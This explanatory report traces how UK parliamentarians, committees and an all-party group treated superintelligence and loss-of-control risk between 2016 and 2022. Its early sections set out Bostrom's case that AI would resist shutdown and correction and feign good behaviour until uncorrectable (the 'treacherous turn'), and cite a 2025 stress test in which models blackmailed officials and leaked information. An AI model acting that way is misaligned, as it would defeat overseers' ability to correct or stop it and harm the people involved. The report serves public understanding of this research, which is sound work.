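# British parliamentarians on superintelligence and catastrophic AI risk, 2016–2022

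## What was being warned about, and how Parliament could take it up

Between 2016 and 2022 the UK Parliament did a good deal of work on artificial intelligence (AI), most of it about jobs, personal data, biased decisions and economic growth. A few members raised a different worry: that machines might one day exceed human intelligence, that people might lose control of them, and that a catastrophe might follow. They raised it in both the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. Committee inquiries touched on it, as did informal groups of members, one full debate in the Lords and a few questions to ministers. Judging how seriously Parliament took the matter requires knowing what these members were claiming and what the rules let them do about it.

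### The terms

Every AI system in use in 2016 was narrow AI, built for one kind of task. AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, could only play the board game Go, but in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most intellectual tasks a person can do, and superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody had built either. The distinction between them matters because an AGI might be no more dangerous than a capable employee, whereas the arguments about extinction mostly concern systems that can outthink the people in charge of them.

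Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The House of Lords Library, which prepares research for peers, distinguished two routes to it in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. Control can lapse passively, when people stop supervising a system because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because they feel they must automate to keep up with competitors. Control can also fail actively, when the system undermines it. The briefing came out after 2022, but its distinction helps in reading the earlier speeches. A peer who complains that no one can explain a bank's lending algorithm is worried about something close to passive loss of control, not about superintelligence.

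In debates on weapons, a similar phrase, "human control", refers to the narrower question of whether a person or a machine decides to use force. That question can arise with a fairly simple missile system.

The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our species. Many writers also count permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future short of extinction, and this report uses that wider sense from here on. Losing control of an AI system need not be an existential risk. As the House of Lords Library notes, the harm would depend on the system's powers and objectives, and the experts who fear the worst have in mind systems with some control over things such as weapons or finance. Existential risks also need not involve AI, since an engineered virus could be one too. This mattered at Westminster,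 where AI sometimes came up as one item on a list of possible disasters.

### The argument

The worry about superintelligence is almost as old as computing; the House of Lords Library cites Alan Turing's *Intelligent machinery: A heretical theory* for its early history. The version that reached Westminster, outlined below, owed most to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

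1. How capable a system is and what it aims at are separate matters. A machine can become very good at reaching a goal without coming to care about anything else. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. People are bad at stating exactly what they want. A programmer's goal always leaves things out, and a system that pursues the stated goal hard enough will sacrifice whatever the programmer forgot to mention. Bostrom's example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which ends by turning everything within reach into paperclips, people included. Researchers call the faulty instruction goal misspecification, and the resulting conflict with human intentions misalignment.
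3. Almost any goal makes some intermediate steps useful. A machine that someone has switched off makes no paperclips, so staying on serves the goal. So does stopping anyone from changing the goal, and so does gathering money or computing power. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence, and it is the reason to expect resistance to correction.
4. If the system is much more capable than the people trying to correct it, the resistance works. A system good at AI research might also improve its own design, and then improve it again, so that the gap opens faster than anyone can respond.

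Nothing here requires a machine that is conscious or hates people, which is why comparisons with Hollywood films miss the point.

A critic can accept that badly specified goals are dangerous but doubt that anyone will build a system capable enough for it to matter, or think the day so distant that the work can wait. Another objection is that engineers would notice bad goals in weaker systems and fix them before building more capable ones. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently capable system would foresee the correction and behave well until it could no longer be corrected. He calls the moment when it stops behaving well the treacherous turn. A third objection is that work on hypothetical machines takes time away from addressing the harm that existing ones do. Even if this is right, it doesn't refute the argument, but it weighs heavily with a legislature that has little time for any subject.

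In 2016 all this was reasoning about systems that nobody had built. By January 2026 the House of Lords Library could cite a 2025 stress test in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave AI models harmless business goals inside a fictional company. Models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. Even then, the Library noted that experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. Members who spoke between 2016 and 2022 had no such evidence and should not be faulted for lacking it.

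### Where the argument stood by 2016

Britain already had an institution devoted to the subject, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords, founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the founders announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, and spent the next nine months trying to establish it. AI was one of several risks that concerned them. "The main threats to sustained human existence now come from people, not from nature," Rees said, in remarks that the South China Morning Post reported alongside the centre's first public lecture.

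Bostrom's book made the argument most fully, but the warnings most people heard in 2014 came from celebrities. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called the unrestrained development of AI an "existential threat", according to the French bioethics news service Gènéthique, in *Hawking* (2014). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about an upgrade to the software he used to communicate, which involved a basic form of AI, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The BBC also reported that others were less gloomy.

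Hawking's reasoning, as reported, was less complete than Bostrom's. In the Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014), he says that advanced AI would "take off on its own, and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate", and that human evolution could not keep up. This covers the speed of AI's self-improvement, but the reports leave out the argument about badly specified goals, which explains why a faster machine would be dangerous. Anyone at Westminster who knew the subject only from the headlines would have seen a famous man's prediction without the reasons for it, which is easy to dismiss.

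These voices were also not wholly independent of one another. The University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) lists both Hawking and Musk among CSER's advisers. By 2016, then, the concern had wide publicity and a serious academic literature, but a fairly small group of people supported it in Britain.

### Ways to raise it in Parliament

A member who took the argument seriously could raise it in several ways, which differ most in whether the government has to respond.

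An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is the easiest option to start and the weakest. These are informal groups of MPs and peers from different parties with a shared interest, and UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* notes that many involve outside organisations in running them. CSER helped run the all-party group for future generations. The House of Commons warns the groups in its rules not to present themselves in a way that leads people to mistake them for select committees. A group can hold meetings, publish papers and invite ministers, but no minister has to come or reply.

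A select committee of either House chooses a topic, takes written and oral evidence and publishes a report with recommendations. According to the House of Commons guidance for witnesses, the government must formally respond and should do so within two months. The deadline is not strict. In a Lords exchange that Parallel Parliament's *Select Committee Reports* reproduces, the Conservative peer Lord Lexden quoted the government's undertaking to reply "if possible, within two months" and complained that the Constitution Committee had waited nearly ten months for a "short, rather perfunctory response" to a substantial report. Still, a committee that makes a recommendation on superintelligence gets a written government position, however brief, whereas the government can pass over the subject if it appears only in the evidence or in a descriptive paragraph.

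Peers can then debate the report, usually in a take-note debate, on a motion that the House "takes note" of it. The wording is neutral, so members seldom vote and the debate settles nothing. But the *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (Office of the Leader of the House of Commons, 2024) says that a minister or government whip must respond to every Lords debate involving government policy. In a time-limited debate of more than four hours, the minister has at least 25 minutes to reply. The guide advises ministers to address all the substantive points that members raise, and to write afterwards about any they cannot cover. A minister with dozens of speeches to answer can easily leave out a remark that only one peer has made.

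Backbenchers can also propose their own laws, known as private members' bills. In the Commons, these bills compete for time on 13 Fridays in each session, or a member can make a ten-minute speech asking leave to bring one in. According to the guide, ministers should attend that speech but are not expected to speak. When peers debate a private member's bill in the Lords, however, a minister or whip replies, under the rule for debates on government policy.

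Questions are the most direct route. An oral question in the Commons has to concern the responsibilities of the department answering that day, and each department answers about once every five sitting weeks. The Lords take four questions a day, addressed to the government as a whole, and spend up to ten minutes on each. The minister's first reply should not exceed 75 words, but the questioner and other peers can then follow up. The Lords procedure was better suited to a subject like superintelligence, because no single department was responsible for it.

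Written questions go to a department, which publishes its answer. The firmest rule covers "named day" questions, for which an MP chooses the date of reply. Under the standing order of the House of Commons (2022), the minister "shall cause an answer to be given" on that date. For ordinary Commons questions, UK Parliament's *Written questions and answers* describes only a convention of answering in about seven days. Peers can expect an answer within 14 days.

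The duty, though, is only to answer, not to answer well. Hansard, the official record of what is said in Parliament, shows this in its report for 2 February 1999. The Conservative MP John Maples had asked every department about its use of RAF and chartered flights, and he complained that the Chancellor had refused to tell him. He quoted the same words of the standing order to the Speaker and asked her to enforce them. She replied that she was not responsible for the answers ministers give. When another MP asked whether there had been an answer at all, she said that there had, so a refusal evidently counted as one. The Leader of the House of Lords took much the same view in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2015), which says that the content of each answer "is a matter for the minister concerned". A member who asked about superintelligence could therefore be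 sure of a reply, but not that it would mention superintelligence.

### The people, and how to grade what they said

Seven parliamentarians recur.

- Lord Rees of Ludlow is Martin Rees, the co-founder of CSER, a former President of the Royal Society and a crossbencher, meaning a peer who belongs to no party group; he spoke in the Lords debate of November 2018.
- Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and co-chaired the all-party group on AI.
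- Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, was Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008.
- Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, is one of the Church of England bishops with seats in the Lords, and served on its AI committee.
- Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, co-chaired the all-party group on AI with Lord Clement-Jones.
- Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, was the first chair of the all-party group for future generations, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced in 2017.
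- Lord Bird, a crossbencher who co-founded the *Big Issue* magazine, campaigned for a law to protect future generations.

Saying that a member "raised" superintelligence tells a reader very little, because members bring subjects up for opposite reasons. This report therefore gives each later case one of three grades, illustrated here with invented sentences.

A member *pressed* the risk by asking for action on it: "Will the Minister fund research now into keeping such systems under human direction?" A member *mentioned* it by raising it without asking for anything: "Some scientists fear that these machines will one day outstrip us." A member *set it aside* by naming it only to move on to another subject: "I leave the robot apocalypse to the film studios and turn to the jobs of lorry drivers."

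The grade depends on what the speaker asked for, not on their tone. A dry request for a government risk assessment counts as pressing, but a solemn speech about the end of humanity counts as a mention if the speaker requests nothing. A call for human control over weapons gets no grade unless the speaker also discusses machines that people could no longer direct or stop.

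## The Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry of 2016

The earliest case is an inquiry into robotics and AI by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party select committee. It opened on 22 March 2016, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, a week after AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol. The committee launched it because the government, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, as the MPs recalled in their report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

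The MPs invited evidence on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues". Loss of control was not on the list, though the last heading could cover it.

### The written evidence

The committee received 67 written submissions. Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, sent one that dealt only with the long term. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* begins with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre. In 1965 Good tried to estimate the economic value of an ultra-intelligent machine. He put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the economy at £100,000 million and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the figure might be a loss.

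Price thought the prospect had changed little in fifty years, except that the commercial incentives to build such a machine had become obvious. He asked the committee to propose a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI and advise on it. He argued that its brief had to be explicitly long-term from the start, or short-term concerns would always push the long-term ones aside. He didn't ask for regulation, because he thought nobody knew how far off such a machine was and a single decisive intervention made no sense.

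Four organisations also sent joint evidence: CSER; the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford; the Global Priorities Project, which the Oxford institute ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism; and the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter on AI research priorities in 2015. The MPs' report records one proposal from this submission. The four groups argued that Britain had unusual expertise in the implications of AI and could best apply it through a "Warnock-style" commission. Baroness Warnock had led an examination of the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. At the first hearing, people who agreed on little else had also favoured the comparison.

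### The hearing of 24 May

The Conservative chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the first session with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". According to the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), she contrasted this with the view that general AI was decades off and asked Nick Jennings, representing the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, where the field stood. He answered that narrow AI was already routine and general AI was "an extremely long way away". Jennings also recommended Warnock as a model, but for the sake of public trust. He thought her work had brought the public along, whereas the promoters of genetically modified crops had engaged people too late.

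Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, then asked a series of questions that came close to the argument about misspecified goals. He asked whether people feared "creating an entity" that they might be unable to control, and how anyone could ensure that a system that learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. Since ordinary software is rarely free of faults, he also asked what would count as adequate safeguards for software that changes as it runs. Jennings said engineers could prove that a fixed program would never do certain things, if they were willing to pay for the tools, but conceded that for adaptive systems this was something "we do not really know how to do in its general form". Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, agreed and called it a fundamental problem.

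Graham Stringer, also Labour, then apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question". In the film, a weapons system called Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on the people who look after it. Stringer asked whether there was any danger of AI getting out of control like that, even in the medium term. Rob Buckingham, who ran the robotics centre RACE, replied that the "sci-fi route" would distract the committee from jobs and growth, and that "Terminator" was a very long way off. Jennings said that nobody in the room would be troubled by it in their lifetime. Stringer tried twice more, suggesting that it might happen in the more distant future and that the panel was not ruling it out. Nelson said that the future was hard to predict, and that harnessing and regulating the technology properly would prevent such scenarios.

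The reference to Skynet made the question easy to dismiss. The panel mostly discussed when a dangerous system might arrive and hardly addressed whether anyone could control it. Nelson did address control, but his answer depended on regulators being able to check how an adaptive system would behave. He and Jennings had agreed a few minutes earlier that nobody could yet do this in general.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, appeared on the second panel with Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on autonomous weapons. Blackwood asked them how close general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident and cited surveys of AI researchers. The average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He added that people who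 choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but they also know it better than outsiders do.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Jennings's assurance. On the surveys' central estimate, anyone in the room under about 45 had a fair chance of living to see human-level AI. But Cotton-Barratt politely said twice that he agreed with the previous panel, and no MP asked him to explain the difference. Blackwood repeated the 10% figure to Moyes and asked whether it helped to talk of AI as the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, as Stephen Hawking had. Moyes, whose subject was human control of weapons, said he had no idea how general intelligence would develop. He wanted a human being to specify the weapons' targets.

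Blackwood then asked what legislators should think about now. Cotton-Barratt told the MPs not to attempt a definitive answer to the long-term questions, but to make sure that any rules written for the next few years would remain robust to "quite radical improvements" in what the systems could do. The Future of Humanity Institute put this more strongly in its own summary of his evidence, which warned governments against implicitly assuming that AI's future capability has a clear upper limit. A rule that is safe only because today's systems are weak would make that assumption.

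On verification, Stringer and Blackwood both asked how people could trust a system that had changed itself since its makers tested it. Cotton-Barratt said there was little research on this. When Blackwood asked whether it was too early for such research, he answered that the shortage was mainly because too few people were doing it. He said it would be too early with most technologies, because research gets easier once there is something built to study, but that AI should be treated differently because its effects could be so large.

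Chris Green, a Conservative, then asked how one would design "value alignment" between a system and human moral codes. No other MP's question that day came as close to the central technical problem. Cotton-Barratt said that many of the people concerned about long-term effects were working on this and were still drawing up research agendas. In his closing advice, he asked the government to support that work, either in universities or through its own studies. He said that reasonable people disagreed about whether making machines act in line with human interests would be easy or hard, so nobody should assume it was easy.

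### June, and a visit to DeepMind

Three members, including Blackwood, visited DeepMind's offices in London on 6 June and met its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The note of the visit lists safety as one of five topics and mentions "safe exploration", the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage.

At the second hearing, on 28 June, Blackwood asked the new witnesses the same opening question about general-purpose machines. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for that day, Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, thought that some of what people see in science fiction films was "probably still a long way away". Rose Luckin of University College London said much the same of general intelligence, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, called it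 "a very distant prospect". Unlike Cotton-Barratt, none of them gave a date or a probability for it. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte warned that fascination with advanced AI could hide the automation already happening in ordinary workplaces.

The inquiry then turned to jobs and productivity. Osborne and his Oxford colleague Carl Frey had estimated that about 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, and the final report included this figure. It also included Osborne's remark that researchers were "not where we would want to be" in verifying their algorithms, because they had treated interpretation as secondary to performance.

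### What went into the report

Blackwood's time as chair ended on 19 July, and Tania Mathias, a Conservative, took over as interim chair. Five members met on 13 September to agree the report, which the committee published on 12 October as HC 145. Daniel Zeichner, who would soon chair the all-party group for future generations, had sat on the committee during that parliament, but he is not listed as present at the two hearings or the September meeting.

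The report has 99 numbered paragraphs and an annex. These are the passages that touch on safety, control or the long term.

| Place | Matter |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 6 | AGI does not exist, and people disagree about when or whether it will; Hawking's warning against dismissing the idea |
| Paragraphs 39–42 | Verifying that systems work as intended, and the special difficulty with systems that adapt |
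| Paragraphs 56–58 | Autonomous weapons and human control over the use of force |
| Paragraph 59 | Some of the more transformational effects "might still be decades away" |
| Paragraph 65 | British expertise, with the Oxford and Cambridge centres as examples; the Warnock proposal |
| Paragraphs 71–74 | Conclusions on ethics, including safety and verification; the proposed Commission |
| Annex | The visit to DeepMind |

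Excluding weapons and the general conclusions, that makes seven of the report's 99 paragraphs. Only three of the seven (6, 59 and 65) concern general AI or the long term, and two of those contain only a clause or a couple of names on the subject. The word "existential" appears in the main text only in the name of the Cambridge centre.

The strongest language in the committee's report is in paragraph 6, which quotes a 2014 warning by Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee did not comment on the warning, and the next paragraph explains the difference between robotics and AI.

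The passage on verification has more substance. Innovate UK had told the MPs that "no clear paths exist" for checking autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. The committee countered by citing DeepMind's reported work with Oxford academics on a "kill switch". A system that learns from rewards may receive fewer of them when a person interrupts it, and so learn to avoid interruption. The work aimed to let people interrupt such a system repeatedly without teaching it to do this. The problem is a small, practical version of Bostrom's reason for expecting machines to resist correction. The committee presented the work as a sign of progress in making software reliable and did not connect it with the warning in paragraph 6.

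The MPs cited Cotton-Barratt on AlphaGo's opaque play, transparency, patient data, Britain's leading position and who should help to write the rules, but they used little of his evidence on powerful general AI. They left out the survey dates, his advice on robust rules and his answer on alignment. In paragraph 59 they cited his argument that powerful general AI deserves attention even if it is decades off, using it to support a broader claim that the ethical and legal issues AI raises deserve attention now.

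### The Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The committee's main recommendation on ethics was to set up a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments" in AI, establish principles for the technology's development and use, and advise the government on any regulation needed "on limits to its progression". The committee wanted the commission to include computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and members from industry, campaign groups and the public.

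The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the committee had relied on Cotton-Barratt's testimony about British intellectual leadership to recommend the Commission. That is fair as far as the idea of a Commission goes, though the innovation charity Nesta had also proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" and the report cites both ideas. But the MPs' reasons for wanting a Commission differed from the evidence about long-term risk. They listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, all of which arise with narrow AI. The commissioners could have read the phrase about limits to AI's progression as covering superintelligence, but nothing obliged them to consider it. Price had asked for an explicit long-term brief to prevent this.

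The Turing Institute, the proposed host, wrote to Stephen Metcalfe, by then the committee's chair, on 21 October. The trade site Tech Monitor reported that the institute welcomed the report and offered to take a leading role. It called this a big step towards an AI ethics board, but the decision lay with ministers.

The government's interest seems to have been elsewhere. In a letter of 30 November, 10 Downing Street (2016) summarised the committee's report as a case for better coordination through a government strategy, and for skills in science and mathematics. The summary does not mention the Commission, though it was brief because the Prime Minister was replying to a different report on the same technologies. On 19 December the business department answered a written question about a White House report on AI by pointing to work at the Royal Society and the British Academy (Parallel Parliament,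 *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

The government published its formal response on 16 January 2017, three months after the report and a month later than the guidance for select committees recommends. The next day the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and regulation. This was much weaker than a promise to create a new body, and no standing Commission on AI ever opened at the Turing Institute. Even if the government had plainly accepted the recommendation, it might not have created one. In March 2015 a minister had agreed to set up a leadership council for robotics, but Buckingham told the MPs, "It did not happen; there was a change of Government".

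### The committee's position and the headlines

In the press release for the report, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), Mathias said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*, and that present systems had narrow and specific roles. But she also thought that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact". The report concluded that it was "too soon" for sector-wide regulations, but vital that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions begin now. Cotton-Barratt likewise thought it too early for definitive rules, but the scrutiny he had in mind included machines far more capable than any the committee discussed.

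Some of the press used headlines about robots for stories on other subjects. Tech Monitor ran Mathias's remarks about voice recognition and board games, followed by a story on ethics, driverless cars and medical diagnosis, under a headline about Britain being unready for a robot uprising. Silicon UK's *MPs Say Government Must Consider The Impact Of AI* used the subheading "Rise of the robots" for a passage on the government's lack of leadership. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought that the MPs had warned of a machine takeover, but their only reference to the idea was one quotation from Hawking.

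The report's grade is *mentioned* because the committee named the danger in paragraph 6 but based no request on it. The case for the Commission would be the same without that paragraph. Dowd, Green and Stringer also mentioned the danger, asking witnesses serious questions about it but demanding nothing of the government. Blackwood asked more about it than anyone, though she closed the first panel by offering to draw the committee back from "the apocalyptic abyss". Mathias's *Star Wars* line came closest to setting the subject aside. The people who pressed for action in 2016, Price and Cotton-Barratt, did not sit in Parliament.

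## The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence

Chris Green, who had asked the witnesses about value alignment at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2016, soon became secretary of a new all-party group on AI. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party, also recorded as present that day, became one of its vice-chairs. Stephen Metcalfe, by then the committee's chair, led the group jointly with Lord Clement-Jones. At least two officers had therefore heard Owen Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for far more powerful machines. The group was informal and free to choose its own subjects, but it chose not to pursue his case at its first evidence meeting.

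### Officers and sponsors

The group began work in January 2017, after an extraordinary general meeting in 2016, according to Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, was treasurer. The other vice-chairs were the Labour MP Mark Hendrick, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer, and the crossbench peers Lord Janvrin and Lord Broers. A membership list from Big Innovation Centre (2018) also includes Greg Clark, Matt Hancock and Margot James, all ministers at the time, and Graham Stringer, who had asked "the 'Terminator' question".

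The Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank that works with companies on innovation, was the group's secretariat. It published the group's reports and handled enquiries, and outside organisations paid it for this work. The sponsors below come from the copy of the official register in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*.

| Period | Organisations paying for the secretariat |
|---|---|
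| January 2017 to January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| January 2020 to January 2021 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution, CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
| January 2021 to January 2023 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |

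The entries that begin in July 2018 and July 2019 give only the Big Innovation Centre's name. The copy has no sums for any entry and records no direct payments to the group, so it does not show how much the secretariat cost or which sponsor paid most. Deloitte, PwC and the law firm Olswang, under its own name or that of the merged firm, are on every list.

### "The Hollywood version"

The group held its first evidence meeting in the Commons on 20 March 2017 to establish what AI meant. Metcalfe chaired it, and 113 people attended. Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, distinguished weak AI, which automates a specific task, from strong AI, which would match human intellectual ability. This is close to the distinction between narrow AI and AGI.

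Big Innovation Centre's *What is AI?* (2017) describes strong AI as "the Hollywood version" and gives Skynet as an example. It says the ideal strong AI would have a human form and human senses, and would go through the same education as a child. Bostrom's argument about superintelligence doesn't require a body or a childhood, so a reader who met the subject here would have mistakenly learned to associate it with an artificial person.

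The participants then agreed to consider only narrow AI because most existing applications were narrow. They applied this limit to "likely future impacts" as well as present uses. This was a weak inference, since the narrowness of today's systems does not indicate what systems will be like in twenty years. A year earlier, the Future of Humanity Institute had warned the Commons committee against this kind of unstated assumption about the limits of AI.

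Most of the experts who gave evidence would have been comfortable with it. Wooldridge did not expect a human-level machine "in the immediate future" and thought machine learning offered no route to one. The main risks he saw were unemployment, inequality and the loss of privacy. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who had written several books on AI, went further, stating in her written evidence that she did not expect human-level intelligence this century, "still less" anything beyond it. Alex Housley, the founder of the machine-learning company Seldon, agreed that researchers were a long way from human-level intelligence.

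Housley also quoted I. J. Good's remark that the first ultra-intelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". He left out the condition that ends Good's sentence, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, so the quotation reads as a remark about progress rather than control.

Rodolfo Rosini, who ran the company Weave.AI, was the only contributor to challenge the narrow scope. In written evidence he urged the group to ignore the difference between general and specialised AI, because systems would keep becoming more flexible and need less supervision until they could do any task. He wrote that a superintelligent AI might be one of the last technologies humanity had to invent, and he wanted Britain to have it first, "within our borders, under our control, and for our benefit". He was concerned with which country would control it and did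 not ask whether any country could.

By the end, the group had concluded that the opportunities of AI far outweighed the risks, provided people dealt with its effects on employment, inequality and privacy.

### The rest of the 2017 programme

The table lists the year's eight evidence meetings and the main subject of each, based on the programme in Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017).

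| Date in 2017 | Title | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | What is AI to you? | Definitions |
| 27 March | Ethics and Legal: Decision making and Moral Issues | Ethics |
| 26 June | Ethics and Legal: Data Capitalism | Data |
| 10 July | Markets and AI-Enabled Business Models | Business |
| 11 September | Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI | Governance |
| 16 October | Inequality, Education, Skills and Jobs | Work |
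| 30 October | International Perspective and Exemplars | Other countries |
| 6 December | AI Christmas Reception: A Positive Vision of the Future with AI | Reception |

The group held one meeting each on ethics, data, business and work. It held none on health, though witnesses discussed it at several points. No meeting was about AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

The meeting of 27 March came closest to discussing catastrophic AI risk. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at Sheffield, asked which decisions people should hand to machines, and argued that they should never hand over the use of violent force. Rajinder Tumber, a security consultant at BAE Systems who also wrote novels about AI, discussed the difficulty of giving a machine values. According to Big Innovation Centre's *Ethics and Legal in AI* (2017), he described two methods. Engineers could write in a rule, but every rule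 has exceptions, and a machine told to maximise happiness might kill one man and use his organs to save five. Or the machine could learn from people, but people are poor teachers. Tumber then asked what guarantee there was that a military system taught by people would not "turn rogue", like the computer in the film *I, Robot* that decides to protect humanity by taking away its freedom.

His first example is the problem of the misspecified goal, and the film is a crude version of the rest. Tumber did not explain why such a system would resist correction or how capable it would have to be, and the discussion moved to other subjects. Many questions from the floor were about who would be liable when an automated decision caused harm. Ben Hawes, an official at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, told the group that "what Hollywood tells us about AI isn't true". He thought an operator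 should always be watching the machine.

Clement-Jones, who was chairing, said that people needed transparency to know "what decisions we are preparing to give away". That concern is close to passive loss of control, but it applied to mortgages and medical advice, and the group discussed audit trails, liability rules and clear explanations as remedies. Artificial Lawyer's *UK Lawmakers Debate AI's Legal & Regulatory Issues* (2017) opened its account of the evening with Metcalfe's question about whether Britain needed an ombudsman for algorithmic decisions.

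In July Clement-Jones set out his own view in a paper for the group, *Readiness for AI* (Clement-Jones, 2017), which dealt mainly with the professions, skills, bias and company ethics boards. Near the end he quoted Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race. He replied, "I wouldn't be so pessimistic", but gave no reason for disagreeing and turned to trust, ethical behaviour and transparent algorithms. Earlier he had called it vital to treat AI "as a tool not as a technology that controls us", but by this he meant that machine learning should have a clear purpose and benefit people.

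### The findings of December 2017

By the end of the year the group had held 15 events, including dinners, receptions and advisory board meetings, and recorded 45 MPs and seven peers as participants. Its main recommendation, in Big Innovation Centre's *APPG AI Findings 2017* (2017), was to appoint a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office. The minister would coordinate the government's new AI bodies, promote the use of AI nationwide, maintain public trust in it and make Britain a competitive leader in the field.

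The six policy areas under this were data, skills, accountability, infrastructure, trade, and "innovation and entrepreneurship", with some 25 calls for action between them. Health had no area of its own and was mentioned only in passing, among the public services that could use AI and the fields in which algorithms influenced decisions. AGI, superintelligence and loss of control did not appear in any of the six areas or in the minister's proposed duties.

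The section on accountability was the most critical of the industry. The group wanted organisations to answer for their algorithms' decisions, keep standard records of how the algorithms reached those decisions, and face auditors acting as a watchdog. It also wanted an international forum to "horizon scan the future of AI technologies". That forum could have discussed superintelligence, as could the Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but neither would have had to.

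### From 2018 to 2022

The documents become sparse after 2017. For 2018 there are a leaflet with the same six policy areas and Big Innovation Centre's *AI Regulation & Ethics*, which describes a meeting on how to make ethics part of business decisions, who is responsible for algorithms, and which bodies could audit them. A July 2018 meeting on making AI safe for humans is not counted here because CSER recorded it as an event of the all-party group for future generations.

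There is little evidence for 2019 and 2020 beyond the list of sponsors. A 2021 leaflet from the Big Innovation Centre lists face recognition and national security in place of trade among the group's six areas. It also calls the group Parliament's "permanent authoritative voice" on all AI matters, though the group had no official status. In March 2022 the group took evidence on the government's National AI Strategy, the subject of the Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022).

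Superintelligence was therefore certainly absent from the programme in 2017 and probably absent in later years. A list of policy areas doesn't rule out a single meeting on superintelligence, or a speaker who raised it at a meeting on something else.

### Sponsors or convictions

One explanation for the result is that the sponsors and the secretariat steered the group towards the adoption of AI. Three of the five speakers at the first meeting came from PwC, EDF Energy and Oxford University, all of which were on the group's list of supporters. The secretariat said its aim was to "create great companies", and by 2021 it was offering businesses the chance to influence future regulation as a benefit of membership. A partner at Deloitte, which helped fund the secretariat throughout, warned the Commons inquiry that fascination with advanced AI distracted people from ordinary automation.

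None of this proves that anyone kept a subject off the agenda. The secretariat printed Rosini's objection and Sharkey's attack on autonomous weapons, and the findings included audits that companies might not have welcomed. Boden, the firmest sceptic about human-level AI among the scientists at the first meeting, did not work for a sponsor. The documents do not record who proposed or rejected topics, and without the sponsorship amounts it is hard to judge how much the secretariat depended on any one company.

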